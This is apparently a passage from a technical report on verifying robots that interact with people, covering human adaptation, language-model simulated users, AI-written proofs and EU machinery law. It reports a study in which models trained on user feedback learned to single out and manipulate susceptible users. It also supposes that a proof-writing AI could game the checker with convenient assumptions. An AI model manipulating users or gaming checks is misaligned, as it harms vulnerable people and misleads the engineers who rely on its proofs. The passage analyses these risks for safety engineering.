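Every human model in the earlier sections describes people as they were when somebody designed or measured the model. Kress-Gazit and colleagues warn that people adapt. As they get used to a robot, they become less careful, give it less room and cut corners. If they come to trust its autonomy, they may also steer it less, which gives it less information about what they want. Some of these changes take hours and others take months. The robot may adapt in turn, and the two can settle into habits that nobody planned, much as drivers in different countries develop their own customs.

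A robot that talks can affect people's behaviour in many more ways. In a Markov decision process, the person's reactions are part of the transition probabilities, which engineers have to estimate for every action the robot can take. The hospital robot in Milan had only a few signals, such as "start" and "stop", so a team could in principle measure how people react to each. A robot with a language model can say almost anything. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10⁶⁰ possible strings of 20 words. Nearly all are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to measure people's reactions to each.

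Training can make this worse, because the policy may learn which people are easiest to influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get good feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. A human model that assigns everyone the same average level of trust could not represent this targeting. The users were simulated, so the study does not show how often it would happen with real people.

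Suppose 70 per cent of patients follow a care robot's scripted instruction, and the company trains the robot to raise this to 95 per cent. More patients then arrive at their appointments, but if the robot misreads a room number, more also go to the wrong place. A safety calculation that still uses 70 per cent underestimates how many. The evacuation experiments give little reason to expect people to notice the mistake.

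One remedy is to restrict what the robot may say when safety is at stake. If a robot gives medicine instructions only in ten approved sentences, engineers need to measure people's reactions to just those ten. Engineers can also allow any reaction in the model and require the property to hold whether or not the person obeys. Persuasion has little effect on contact filters, although a robot that tells somebody to hurry could make them walk faster than the filter assumes.

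### Language models as practice people

Trials with real people are slow, so developers of conversational AI often use a second language model to play the user. It can produce thousands of conversations overnight, including rude or confused ones that no engineer thought of. This finds faults in the same way as simulation-based testing, and a failure is useful if a real person could plausibly have said what the simulated user said.

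Success is harder to interpret because a robot and a simulated user built on the same or similar language models may read an ambiguous sentence the same way. A nurse who says "take it to the doctor" may mean any of three doctors, but a simulated nurse who shares the robot's guess would never complain, so the test would miss a wrong guess. As with the four Care-O-bot models, tests that miss the same faults add little to each other.

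Recent comparisons suggest that simulated users are too easy to deal with. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues found that models trained as helpful assistants are bad at simulating users, and that better assistants tend to be worse at it. They trained a model to behave like real users, who are often vague and spread their request over several messages. When this model replaced the usual simulated user in conversations about mathematics and programming, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 74.6 to 57.4 per cent.

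*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks. The AI's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Testing with simulated users underestimated the AI's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, so an average over all users would have hidden which users it represented worst.

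Both studies concern typed conversations. A simulated user for a home robot would also have to reproduce how people move, hesitate and reach for things, and there is no reason to expect this to be easier. Developers can reduce the risk that the simulated user and the robot make the same mistakes by using a different family of models for each, but models trained on much the same text may still share many of them. The only direct test is to compare the simulated users with real ones doing the same task with the same robot.

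### Do AI-written proofs help?

Formal proof used to take an enormous amount of work. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years. AI systems have since greatly reduced that work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of test problems language models could verify in the programming language Dafny rose from 68 to 96 per cent within about a year. A small program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

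AI systems could repair several weaknesses in the older robot studies. They could try to prove that a translator like the one from Brahms to PROMELA is correct, which is still unproven, if the source code is available. They could also write the four models needed to find out why the Care-O-bot properties failed, or repeat the hospital calculations for hundreds of values of each guessed probability. Teams avoided many of these jobs mainly because they were tedious.

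None of this shows whether patients obey 70% or 90% of instructions. Validating a human model requires observing people, which AI makes only slightly easier. For example, AI can search recordings for behaviour that the model cannot reproduce, but somebody still has to make the recordings.

Using AI to make proofs easier to produce may create a new problem. The quickest way to finish a difficult proof is often to add an assumption that rules out the runs that make it difficult. An AI system rewarded for completed proofs might therefore assume that only one operator enters the cell or that the doorbell stops ringing, and the proof checker would accept the result. Engineers can guard against this by fixing the human model and the property before the AI starts, and by requiring a person to approve any later change to either as a safety decision.

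Checks written by AI need the same care. Wan and colleagues describe Code-as-Monitor, in which a model writes a program that monitors the robot for violations. The system tests whether the program runs, but not whether it checks for the right thing.

### What European law will require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery applies from 20 January 2027. A correction changed the date from 14 January (IBF Solutions, *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*).

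The strictest rules concern machine learning in safety functions, such as stopping a robot when a person comes close. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of machinery whose safety must be assessed by an independent body rather than the manufacturer. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring ...", and another covers machines with built-in systems that have such behaviour.

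The regulation also requires that self-evolving control systems that operate with some autonomy not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Software that ensures safety must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. A filter can enforce a limit on movement space and an engineer can verify it, but a limit on the task is much harder to state for a robot sold to do whatever chore its owner describes.

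The regulation also gives no technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour", as Cristal Standards (2025) points out. The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the customer's home, but it is less clear whether it covers one that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes. This matters even for a robot with a conventional safety filter, because the filter needs data on where people are. EUROGIP gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety, and such systems usually rely on trained networks.

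In January 2026, industry groups asked for more time. According to CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), the requirements for control systems were unclear, and the technical standards explaining how to meet them were not due until late 2026. In July, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the start date but took machinery out of the direct scope of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.
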